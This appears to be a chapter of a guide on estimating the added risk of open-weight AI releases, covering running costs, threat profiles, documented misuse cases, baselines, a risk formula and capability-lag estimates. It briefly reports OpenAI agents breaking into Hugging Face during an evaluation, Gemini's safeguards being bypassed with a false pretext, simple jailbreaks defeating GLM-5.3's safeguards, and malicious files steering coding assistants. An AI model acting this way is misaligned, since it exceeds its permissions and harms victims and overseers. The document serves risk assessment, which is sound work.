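The largest models are still hard to run. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. In *What Kimi K3 Costs to Run*, Dugan (2026) calculates that even a single user needs about 1.5 terabytes of memory and, in practice, at least eight specialised chips. Renting them from DigitalOcean, the hosting company that published the article, costs about $38 an hour, or $27,800 a month. Fine-tuning requires at least twice as much memory for the weights. Moonshot released a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). In *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, 问舟 (2026) reports that it is just as large and considers it practically impossible to run on a consumer graphics card.

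Tse and colleagues conclude that costs like these concentrate the risk from frontier open-weight models among well-resourced actors. That seems right for attackers who want to retrain such a model or run it privately for months. But an attacker in Zhang's lowest money tier could still afford to run one for a day, which costs about $900 at $38 an hour, provided that a company will rent out the machine for that long and the attacker can set it up.

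Hosting services remove most of the remaining difficulty. Dugan puts the price of using Kimi K3 at $3 per million tokens (word fragments) sent to it and $15 per million it produces, and estimates that a heavy user would pay at most about $750 a month. The user needs no special hardware and little more skill than it takes to use a chatbot. Tse and colleagues want hosts to do more of the identity checks and monitoring, but Dugan reassures customers that many hosts don't store what users send. That privacy is useful to criminals as well as to legitimate customers such as hospitals. An assessor should therefore find out which companies are likely to host the model, whether they will also host derivatives, and what they check.

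Attackers can also avoid the cost by using smaller derivatives. More than half of the modified models in Sokhansanj's study came in a format designed for consumer hardware, and some with 14 billion weights complied with requests as readily as others with 70 billion. But a small model may comply with every request and still be bad at the task. Both versions therefore need testing, because a test of the full-sized model can overstate what somebody with a laptop would get.

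### One criminal group under three kinds of release

Zhang's criminal group can serve as a worked example once its tier codes are corrected. Zhang describes the group as having intermediate skill with AI and rented infrastructure, but codes its skill as Advanced, one tier higher, and its infrastructure as Dedicated, two tiers higher. The graduate's code for skill with AI is also too high. Errors like these matter because the ability to run a private copy of a model begins at the second tier. The table follows Zhang's descriptions, not the codes.

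| Attribute | Closed | Open-weight | Open-source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication: Intermediate | Can only send prompts | Can run a copy, including someone else's derivative | Same, and lacks the skill to use the training code |
| Domain knowledge: Aware | Model may refuse to fill the gaps | A derivative will try to fill them | Same |
| Organisation: five people | Can open several accounts, which the developer may link | Can work in parallel unobserved | Same |
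| Infrastructure: General | Needs only ordinary computers | Rents machines or uses a smaller model | Same |
| Money: $50,000–$1 million | Buys a great deal of use, until a ban | Easily covers a week on eight rented chips, about $6,400 | Same, but too little to retrain a frontier model |
| Time: one day to one week | A ban could use up much of it | Loses some time to setting up, none to bans | Same, and too short for most retraining |

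Testers should allow a week for each kind of release, split across several sessions and several people. Zhang recommends allowing for the time participants need to learn an unfamiliar set-up, since real attackers would already know their own. In the closed test, the developer's monitoring should be running, and banned testers should have to use part of their week to regain access.

The budget should be at least $50,000, the bottom of the group's tier, with a separate result for a higher budget. If all of it went to the hosted version of Kimi K3, $50,000 would buy about 3.3 billion output tokens. Few criminals would spend their whole budget on computing, so the testers need to state what share they assumed. Many tests use far smaller budgets, and Zhang cites work by the UK AI Security Institute in which success rates on hacking tasks were higher with larger token budgets.

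The number of attempts an attacker can make depends heavily on how the model is released. Researchers often report the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in a given number of tries, such as five or a hundred. Five tries may be reasonable for a closed model if each suspicious request puts an account at risk. A hundred is more realistic for public weights, because the group can rehearse in private for as long as it can pay for the machine. An attempt against a real company can still alert its defenders, so a threat model needs separate limits for private rehearsals and live attempts.

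Testers should have ready-made agent software in every case, because it takes little skill to use and RAND's second result shows how much difference it can make. The closed test uses the product as customers get it, with its filters on. The open-weight test needs a derivative, but none exists before release, so the developer has to make one to stand in for what a skilled team might later publish. For gpt-oss, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure and a seven-figure computing budget. The criminal group could not do that work itself, but could use the result if someone else published it.

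An open-source release needs no extra test for this group because, according to Zhang, training a frontier model costs more than $10 million. An expert who could use the published data and code to retrain a small specialised model would need a separate profile.

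## Trace how misuse and accidents happen

After describing an attacker, the assessor lists the steps that lead from having a model to someone getting hurt. For each step, the assessor asks what the attacker needs, whether a model supplies it, how the attacker would manage without one, and who could intervene. An attacker may well use a model at every step without depending on it for any of them. The model makes a difference at steps that would fail, or be much smaller in scale, without it.

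### Fraud, step by step

Fraud is the easiest harm to break into steps because OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) already divides scams into making contact, stirring up emotion and extracting money. One operation, very likely based in Cambodia, bought social media adverts for a fake dating service and aimed them at Indonesian men with expensive tastes. A chatbot posing as a receptionist greeted anyone who clicked and sent them to Telegram, a messaging app. There, human workers and an automated system sent the men flirtatious messages and pressed them to pay for a series of "tasks". Finally, the scammers invented fees, collected one last large payment and blocked the victim.

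ChatGPT wrote the adverts, but OpenAI thinks their targeting was a key driver of engagement, so the advertising account probably mattered more than the text. The model mattered more in the conversations. It translated between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and automation may have helped the gang handle hundreds of targets at a time. The scam then succeeded only if the payment went through. Romance scams are much older than AI, so this one could have happened without a model, though it would probably have been smaller or more expensive to run.

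Three steps won't cover every fraud. Anthropic (2025) found criminals using AI earlier in the process, to profile victims from stolen data and to create synthetic identities. An assessor should add these steps where they apply.

### Where each developer can intervene

The table breaks four harms into general steps. It shows whether a developer can intervene while the harm is under way, assuming anyone using an open-weight model runs a private copy. If they use a hosting company instead, that company can do some of what the developer of a closed model could.

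| Step | What a model can add | Closed developer | Open-weight developer | Who else could intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud: contact | Adverts and messages in the victim's language | Yes | No | Advertising and phone companies |
| Fraud: winning trust | Translation, many conversations at once | Yes | No | Messaging services |
| Fraud: payment | Scripts and forged documents | Partly: can refuse the documents, can't stop the payment | No | Banks |
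| Cyberattack: research on targets | Faster searching and sorting | Partly: it looks like ordinary research | No | Hardly anyone |
| Cyberattack: break-in | Tools, deceptive messages, direct execution | Yes | No | The target's own defences |
| Cyberattack: theft and staying hidden | Sorting stolen data, rebuilding detected tools | Yes, if it notices in time | No | The target's monitoring |
| Abuse imagery: adapting a model | The starting model | Yes | No | Sites that share models |
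| Abuse imagery: generation | The images themselves | Yes | No | Nobody, if it happens offline |
| Abuse imagery: distribution | Almost nothing | No | No | Platforms, hotlines, police |
| Biological harm: learning and planning | Explanations and advice | Yes | No | Hardly anyone |
| Biological harm: getting materials | Some advice | Partly: can refuse the advice | No | Suppliers and regulators |
| Biological harm: laboratory work | Help when something goes wrong | Partly: can refuse the advice | No | Whoever oversees the laboratory |
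| Biological harm: use | Little | No | No | Health services, which can limit the damage |

The type of release matters most at steps where a closed developer could intervene and hardly anyone else can, such as the offline generation of abuse imagery. It matters least at steps where neither a closed nor an open-weight developer has any influence. An open-weight developer has to act before publication, mainly by filtering the training data, which can help at the biology and imagery steps.

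The biology rows rely more on reasoning than on recorded cases. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help for novices trying to develop biological weapons. This precaution doesn't show that anyone had received such help. Some users do try, though. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists biological misuse among seven kinds of activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Even with good advice, an attacker needs materials and laboratory skill. If trials showed that novices fail in the laboratory with or without a model, better explanations at the planning step would add little risk.

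### Misuse of hosted models

Anthropic also describes a Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group used AI to research targets, run phishing campaigns (messages that trick people into giving up access), carry out parts of the break-ins and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. A well-staffed intelligence service could already do most of this, but the group's response to security software looks new. Attackers used to lose time replacing a tool once it was detected, whereas this group had AI agents watch for detections and rebuild the tool until nothing flagged it. Anthropic concludes that capable attackers could, at least in theory, get round new detections faster than defenders can produce them.

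An assessor would therefore conclude that the model helped the group most with staying hidden. Anthropic can ban the accounts involved, but if the group ran the same system on a capable enough downloaded model, the defenders would have to respond without a provider's help.

A closed developer also has to act quickly. In another of Anthropic's cases, criminals used one stolen credential to take full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Members of the same loose collective stole a target's keys for AI services and used one key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. Identity checks do little to stop this kind of misuse, because the account belongs to a victim.

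Selling stolen AI accounts has become a business. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, reports that average prices for stolen access to Gemini, Claude and AI coding tools more than doubled in 2026. Criminals are paying for closed models even though they could download open-weight ones for free, perhaps to get better performance or to avoid the cost of hardware. Open-weight models have therefore not fully replaced closed ones for them.

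Hosting a model gives its developer information about misuse as well as some control over it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes an Iranian state-sponsored group that asked Gemini for help with a script containing the address of the group's control server and its encryption key. These details helped Google disrupt the campaign. The publisher of a downloaded model would never have seen the script. But the "yes" entries in the table mean only that a developer can intervene, not that the intervention will work. Gemini refused to help a group linked to China find weaknesses in a compromised system, then helped after the group claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition.

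Attackers can also use an open-weight model without downloading it. Google found that the Russian state-backed group APT28 had built malware that ran on victims' machines in Ukraine and sent requests to Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model, through Hugging Face's hosted interface. The group probably used stolen access keys. Hugging Face could cancel the keys, but Alibaba could do nothing about the attack. An incident record should therefore note how the attacker reached the model as well as how the developer released it.

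### Misuse of downloaded models

Private copies of models seldom appear in company threat reports, and when they do, it is often because the same person also used a hosted model. Anthropic found a consultant, probably based in Mali's capital, who was using Claude to build a surveillance platform for the country's intelligence service. The platform monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, which ended Claude's help with the engineering. But the platform uses AI models on local machines, so the ban did not affect its operation.

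OpenAI also saw signs of activity outside its own service. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and ChatGPT refused. Later that month the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The user's reports on the wider programme mentioned locally run copies of DeepSeek and Qwen, but it isn't proven that those models did the work ChatGPT had declined. The posts OpenAI found attracted almost no attention. OpenAI would have known much less about the campaign if the user had used only local models.

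Besides the thousands of language models with their refusals removed, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites research that found open-weight variants fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks. This shows that criminals can get such models, but it is little evidence of how much harm they do. Sellers' descriptions are also unreliable. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that one criminal toolkit advertised as a custom AI ran on public models, including Gemini.

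The evidence is much stronger for child sexual abuse imagery. *Open Technical Problems* and the Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) both describe modified open-weight image models as the most common tools for generating it with AI. The Foundation is a British organisation that is legally allowed to view such material in order to get it removed. In 2025 its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse. They recorded 3,443 AI-generated videos that year, up from 13 in 2024.

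Offenders prefer models they can run themselves, with no limits on their requests and nobody checking the results. On one dark-web forum in December 2025, analysts found 202 custom models, including some that reproduce the likenesses of known victims. The files are small and work offline, which makes them especially hard to remove from circulation.

Some of these forums ban members who use cloud services such as xAI's Grok Imagine, for fear that the company could identify them. This is unusually direct evidence that monitoring deters offenders, at least in communities that care about anonymity, although they have an unmonitored alternative.

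The Internet Watch Foundation explains in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* that its totals depend partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports. Open video models also became much more widely available in 2025. The rise in videos is too large to dismiss, but it doesn't measure growth in everything that offenders made.

### Why incident counts mislead

Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Moonshot AI can't produce an equivalent figure for downloaded copies of Kimi K3, because the people who use those copies have no accounts with the company. Counting published incidents would therefore make the most closely monitored models look the most dangerous.

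Misuse of a downloaded model is discovered only if a victim, the police or a researcher notices it, and even then they may be unable to identify the model. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described criminals who had a working attack on a previously unknown software flaw. Google was highly confident that they had used AI because the code was full of textbook-style explanations and included an invented severity score. It did not believe they had used Gemini and named no other model, so the case isn't evidence for or against any type of release.

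This bias is weaker for abuse imagery than for fraud or hacking. The images are themselves evidence, and the files sometimes record which model produced them, although offenders can remove that information. A scam message contains much less evidence. Misuse of open image models may be better documented than misuse of open language models partly because investigators can see more of it. Even so, the Internet Watch Foundation believes that a substantial share of abuse imagery circulates through encrypted networks and private devices it cannot monitor.

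Closed developers' records have gaps too. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that attackers increasingly use several models, so each company may see only part of an operation. OpenAI estimated the dating scam's earnings mainly from the scammers' own messages, which it could not verify. Anthropic chose its published cases because they were notable and new, and warns that they aren't typical. Both companies sell access to closed models, and reports about banned criminals help justify that approach. Bengio and colleagues, who don't sell a model, find that scams, blackmail and fake intimate imagery are well documented, but that systematic data on how common or severe they are is limited.

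For each incident, an assessor should record the model, who discovered the misuse, how they identified the model, and whether the attacker used the developer's service, a third-party host or a private copy. Many entries will have to be "unknown", which is better than assigning them to whichever type of release seems more likely.

### Accidents without an attacker

Some harms begin with a user who means well. Suppose a clinic fine-tunes a model on its letters to patients. The letters are harmless, but the training still weakens the model's refusals. The clinic checks that the new model writes clearly, doesn't check how it handles dangerous requests, and puts it on a public website. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets eroded a model's safety training.

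Fine-tuning can weaken a closed model too, but the provider can test the fine-tuned version before anyone uses it. A downloaded model is tested after fine-tuning only if the clinic thinks to do it. An open-weight developer can make such testing more likely by publishing its safety tests with the weights, so that anyone who changes the model can rerun them.

People who spread a backdoored model may not know that an attacker has tampered with it. One person plants hidden behaviour in a model, another compresses the model and republishes it, and a company in a third country builds a product on the copy. The republisher and the company could both check for tampering, but neither has to. *Open Technical Problems* points out that responsibility for the damage is also harder to establish when a model has passed through several jurisdictions.

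Recent supply-chain attacks have often targeted the software around models. Mitchell describes a criminal group, TeamPCP, that planted malicious code on widely used software-sharing sites to steal credentials. In some cases its files got AI coding assistants to run the attackers' scripts. Google Threat Intelligence Group had already seen attackers try to move from compromised AI software into the rest of a company's network, with ransomware and extortion among their aims. These attacks can also hit people who use closed models, so an assessor shouldn't count them as a risk of open weights or as evidence of hidden behaviour in the weights.

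Ordinary flaws can also persist in derivatives, because each owner decides whether to install a fix. The owner of a copy several steps removed from the original may not know that a fix applies to it.

### Whether loss of control belongs in the comparison

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. Tse and colleagues leave it out of their list of risks because they find no substantial evidence that open-weight release makes it worse than closed release does. They plan to add it if such evidence appears. But they adopt the red lines (unacceptable outcomes) of an earlier framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, which cover loss of control. A developer following Tse and colleagues' framework would have to watch for loss of control without an explanation of how the type of release affects it.

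There are good reasons to leave a model's own dangerous tendencies out of a threat model for releases. These tendencies come from training, so they exist before anyone decides how to release the model. A serious incident can also happen before any release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, according to the independent evaluator METR. Public weights may reduce the danger, because outside researchers can examine the model for such tendencies.

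But the type of release does affect what people can do once something has gone wrong, because a closed developer can switch a misbehaving model off everywhere, whereas nobody can stop every copy of a downloaded one. Lack of evidence is also a weak argument, because the original developer might never find out if a downloaded model escaped its operator's control. Tse and colleagues themselves list the developer's loss of visibility among the risks of open release.

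How much this matters depends on the kind of failure. One runaway copy on a rented machine may do less damage than a fault in a hosted system with millions of users, and the company that owns the machine can turn the machine off. Copies that spread across many private machines would be much harder to shut down. An assessor can allow for this by counting the chance that a model starts to act against its operators' wishes as a property of the model, however the developer releases it, and comparing releases by the means they leave for noticing and stopping it.

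## Choose a baseline and estimate the added risk

Tracing the steps of an attack shows where a model could help. To estimate the marginal risk of a release, an assessor subtracts the baseline, which is the risk without the release, from the risk with it. "Without the release" can mean several things, and some of the disagreement about open weights comes from people using different baselines.

### Six steps, and what earlier studies left out

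Kapoor and colleagues divide the estimate into six steps, to be repeated for each kind of misuse:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would carry it out.
2. Describe the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, both technical (such as spam filters) and legal.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, given the answers to the second and third steps.
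5. Judge how easily people could defend against whatever is new, perhaps with the help of AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

In early 2024, "On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" checked one earlier study for each of seven kinds of misuse against its steps for estimating added risk. Six of the studies were incomplete, and only the one on AI-generated child sexual abuse material covered every step.

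The gaps were often in the comparison. A study of pandemic pathogens clearly described the threat of an untrained person obtaining and creating one, but it didn't compare a model's help with what the same person could find online, or examine how people get round the safeguards of closed models. A study of disinformation showed that models make text cheaper to produce, but left out the cost of distributing it, which Kapoor and colleagues expect to be much larger. An incomplete study may still be right about the danger, but it can't establish on its own that open models add to it.

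Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two cases themselves. They found considerable marginal risk for sexual images of people made without their consent. Such images existed long before open models, and one bot using older techniques had produced more than 100,000 of them. But people could fine-tune open models to depict a specific person, non-experts could then use the fine-tuned models, and many of the open models ran on a phone or laptop.

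They judged the marginal risk low for automated tools that find security flaws in software, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the same models. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that more capable models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. The sixth step put both assumptions in writing, so a later assessor can see what to check. They were reasonable in 2024 and need checking again in 2026.

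Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework offers no way to weigh the risks of a release against its benefits and can't cover kinds of misuse nobody has thought of yet.

### Three baselines

An assessor can compare a new model with no AI at all, with the open models people can already download, or with existing closed models and their safeguards. A comparison with no AI shows how much AI matters to a kind of attack, which helps a government plan its defences, but it counts everything older models can already do as risk added by the new one. A comparison with existing open models shows what changes for somebody who already runs a downloaded model. A comparison with closed models shows what changes for somebody who currently has to get past account checks and filters, so the assessor has to test those safeguards as well as the models.

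Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shows how much the choice of baseline matters. In July 2026 two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it on "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network where an attack takes 32 steps. The table uses results from their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which also covers GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for hacking before Kimi K3.

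| Baseline | Evidence | What Kimi K3 seems to add |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | A human expert would need roughly 20 hours for the attack | A lot for a novice, less for a skilled team |
| Existing open models | GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, Kimi K3 step 17 | A clear increase |
| Closed models, safeguards off | The best US models reached step 28.5 on average | Nothing |
| Closed models, safeguards on | Depends on how many attackers get past the safeguards | Possibly a lot |

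The last two rows can reverse a conclusion about added risk. The testers rightly switched off the filters around the US models to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers, including criminals, don't get those versions. Anyone who quoted the 28.5 steps to show that Kimi K3 added no risk would be comparing it with a version most attackers can't use.

Some evidence on the size of this difference comes from a later open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques never worked on safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and attackers may have better techniques than the ones they tried. Still, the gap is so wide that some of it would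 remain even if the results were considerably biased.

Each baseline helps answer a different question, so it is best to report more than one. OpenAI did this when it compared modified versions of gpt-oss with both open and closed models.

### A formula for the added risk

A simple formula puts the attackers, the baseline and the harm together:

*Added risk = number of attackers × chance that each one tries × change in the chance of success × harm per success*

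The assessor works this out for each type of actor and adds up the results. The baseline and the safeguards both affect the total through the change in the chance of success. An attacker stopped by the safeguards gets no help from the new model and has to go back to older tools.

Every number in the next table is invented. The example covers break-ins at small companies over one year, and the new model in it is more capable than any open model so far.

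| | Novices | Criminal groups | State teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10,000 | 500 | 10 |
| Chance of trying | 2% | 40% | 100% |
| Chance of success, no AI | 1% | 20% | 80% |
| Chance of success, existing open models | 5% | 30% | 82% |
| Chance of success, new model without safeguards | 11% | 36% | 83% |
| Share stopped by safeguards if the model is closed | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Harm per success | $50,000 | $500,000 | $5 million |
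| **Added harm, open-weight release** | $600,000 | $6 million | $500,000 |
| **Added harm, closed release** | $60,000 | $3 million | $450,000 |

The last two rows use existing open models as the baseline. For example, 40% of the 500 criminal groups try, which makes 200 attempts. An open-weight release raises their chance of success from 30% to 36%, so 12 more attempts succeed, at $500,000 each, for a total of $6 million. If the developer keeps the model closed and its safeguards stop half the groups, the total is $3 million.

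Across all three types, the open-weight release adds $7.1 million of harm a year and the closed release adds about $3.5 million. Choosing the open-weight release over the closed one therefore adds about $3.6 million of harm a year.

The added risk depends on the baseline as well as the model. Compared with no AI, the open-weight release adds $18.5 million, because the estimate now includes help attackers already get from older open models. If a rival already sells a closed model with the same ability and equally good safeguards, attackers who can get past those safeguards already have that help, so the open-weight release adds only the $3.6 million from attackers who can't. If an equally capable open model is already public, the release adds nothing. With a limit of $5 million a year, a regulator would block the release under the earlier baseline and the no-AI baseline, and allow it under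 the other two.

The $3.6 million a year also stops accumulating once somebody else publishes an equally capable model, because the attackers stopped by the closed model's safeguards can then download that one. If that takes six months, keeping the model closed prevents about $1.8 million of harm.

In this example, the difference between the two releases depends more on the share of criminal groups that get past the safeguards than on the number of novices. Novices are by far the largest group, but they contribute little to the difference. Half of the criminal groups are assumed to get past the safeguards, and if four-fifths did, the difference would halve to $1.8 million a year. The assessor would therefore learn more from testing the safeguards against people with those groups' skills than from counting novices more accurately.

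The formula assumes that the same number of people try with or without the release. That may be wrong for public weights, since nobody can ban a user who practises in private. When the chance of trying changes, the assessor should calculate the expected number of successes with and without the release and take the difference. If the open-weight release doubled the novices' chance of trying to 4%, they would succeed 44 times a year instead of 10. The extra 34 successes would cost $1.7 million, nearly three times the figure in the table.

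A single total also works badly for rare disasters. If an attack could kill thousands of people but nobody can estimate its probability to within a factor of a hundred, the total would mostly reflect the guess at that probability. Such harms belong in a separate estimate with its own range.

NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* calls quantifying marginal risk "extremely difficult", even for someone who could predict a model's performance perfectly. The formula doesn't remove that difficulty, so its totals aren't forecasts. Its main use is to make people state each guess separately, so others can dispute one without rejecting the whole estimate.

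### AISI's comparison of open and closed models

The number of months until an equally capable model is public is one of the few inputs researchers have measured. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) is the most detailed public attempt to measure this for hacking. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both candidates for the most capable open-weight model at hacking when they came out, and then looked for earlier closed models with similar results.

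The first part used 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws, taking programs apart to see how they work, attacking websites and breaking codes. AISI rated 18 of them as suitable for a technical person without security training, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert. Each model had five attempts at each task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each. At all four difficulty levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The 70 tasks are a subset that allows comparison with older models. The same closed models remained the closest matches when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and a limit of 50 million tokens.

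The second part used simulated networks, mainly "The Last Ones", which has about 20 machines in four sections. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished about level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been among the best closed models for hacking.

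AISI concludes from the two parts together that open models trail by four to seven months. Its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had found a gap of six to ten months. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of what it is doing during a long job.

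The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro $0.28. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so its real costs may have differed. Low prices matter to the formula because they let an attacker try more often. An attacker could make about 70 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one Opus run, although each would probably get less far.

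AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so its results probably understate their abilities slightly. The simulated networks had no defenders, no security software and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that reached step 11 might not get that far in a well-defended company. The results don't cover biology or fraud. AISI also warned that the results didn't predict whether open models would match the large jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April.

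Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were the first models to complete all 32 steps. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), Mythos Preview did so in three runs out of ten and GPT-5.5 in two. Kimi K3 did so in one run out of ten in July, about three months later, but by then the best closed models were completing six or seven. On a separate test of attacks on the software behind the Chrome browser, the closed models gained full control in 20 of 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. Three months is therefore a fair estimate of the lag if an attacker needs only one success, but it is too short if the attacker needs a reliable tool.

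AISI's December update, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), covers three new networks with stronger security. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, matched a closed model from June, a lag of about five months. AISI concludes that the gap has stayed broadly the same while public models have become better at hacking.

### Why other estimates differ

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published its own estimate for hacking in October 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 where the best closed models were six to seven months earlier. In December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind.

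The most obvious difference is the ability measured. Raschka used an index of general ability, while AISI and Epoch AI measured hacking. The evidence conflicts on whether open models are further behind on hacking than on general ability, so an assessor can't get a figure for hacking by adding a couple of months to a general one. Epoch AI's own figures fit a longer lag on hacking, since its *Open-weight models* lists a general lag of four months in May. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the reverse. It matched GLM-5.2, a June model, with a closed model from the previous December on overall ability and with one from February on hacking.

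Even within hacking, the result depends on the tasks. In Z.ai's own figures, reported in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Claude Mythos 5 at detecting flaws (84.5% against 83.8%) but much lower at turning them into working attacks (54.4% against 78.0%). An index that gave more weight to detection would show hardly any lag. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weakness in attacks, because a closed model's filters keep answers about attacks out of the data used to train the copy. If this conjecture is right, safeguards on closed models also delay the spread of dangerous abilities to open ones.

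The lag also depends on the date it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. Raschka's 93 days is the lag on December 3, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. AISI compares release dates, so its four to seven months should be compared with Raschka's 64 days. Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use, and points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

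Public tests may also overstate open models' abilities. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, combined about 110 data points from 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. Some of the difference may arise because testers often run open models through outside hosts to keep the questions secret, and those hosts sometimes run the models badly.

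| Source | What it measured | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking tasks and simulated networks | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking; overall ability | About 4 months; about 6 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking index | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index, public models only | 2 months at release, 3 months a month later |
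| *How far behind are open models* | 17 benchmarks | 4–6 months public, 8–10 months private |

All of these estimates measure the past lag, which is the age of the closed model that scores the same as today's best open model. A developer deciding whether to publish needs to know how long it will take an open model to match today's best closed one, and nobody can measure that yet. The past lag is a reasonable guess only if progress continues in much the same way. For hacking, an assessor could use four to seven months and check whether the decision would change at three or ten. In the invented example, keeping the model closed would prevent about $0.9 million of harm over three months and $3.0 million over ten.

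### Small increases that add up

A serious weakness of comparing each release with existing open models is that small increases in risk can add up to a large one that nobody decided to accept. If every new open-weight model raises the risk by 5% over the models already public, someone assessing one release at a time could reasonably approve each of them. After ten releases, the risk would be 1.05^10, or about 1.63, times the original level, a rise of 63%.

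Open models have recently improved in larger steps than that. On the test of attacks on Chrome's software, AISI and CAISI scored GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, at 24% and Kimi K3, released in July, at 32%. In August Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3 on the same benchmark. Z.ai ran its own tests, so the exact rise is uncertain, but the best open model's score seems to have roughly doubled in two months. An assessment of GLM-5.3 that used only Kimi K3 as a baseline would have left out the rise from 24% to 32%.

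The remedy is to keep a second baseline that doesn't move, such as the best open model on a fixed date, and to report the total increase in risk since that date alongside the increase from the latest release.

The 63% figure assumes that defences don't improve. If better defences cut the risk by 5% between one release and the next, the risk after ten releases would be about 2% lower than at the start. Ten equally capable models also wouldn't produce ten separate increases, because an attacker needs only one of them. The increases accumulate when each model can do something that earlier ones couldn't, or can do the same things more cheaply, and when attackers benefit faster than defenders.

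Developers reply that withholding a model achieves little when equally capable ones are already public. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* applies this argument to the restrictions on Mythos. The argument is correct for a model that has public equals, since releasing it doesn't change the attacker's chance of success and the formula therefore gives zero added risk. But a public model is equal in this sense only if it performs as well at the task in the threat model, runs on hardware the attacker can get, and costs about the same to use. A new model that matches an older one in capability still adds risk if it runs on a laptop and the older one doesn't.

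The reply is much weaker when an equal model is expected but not yet available. Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, about five months before it judged that GLM-5.3 had brought similar abilities to the public. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software in that time. Finding a flaw doesn't fix it, but it lets defenders start working on a fix.

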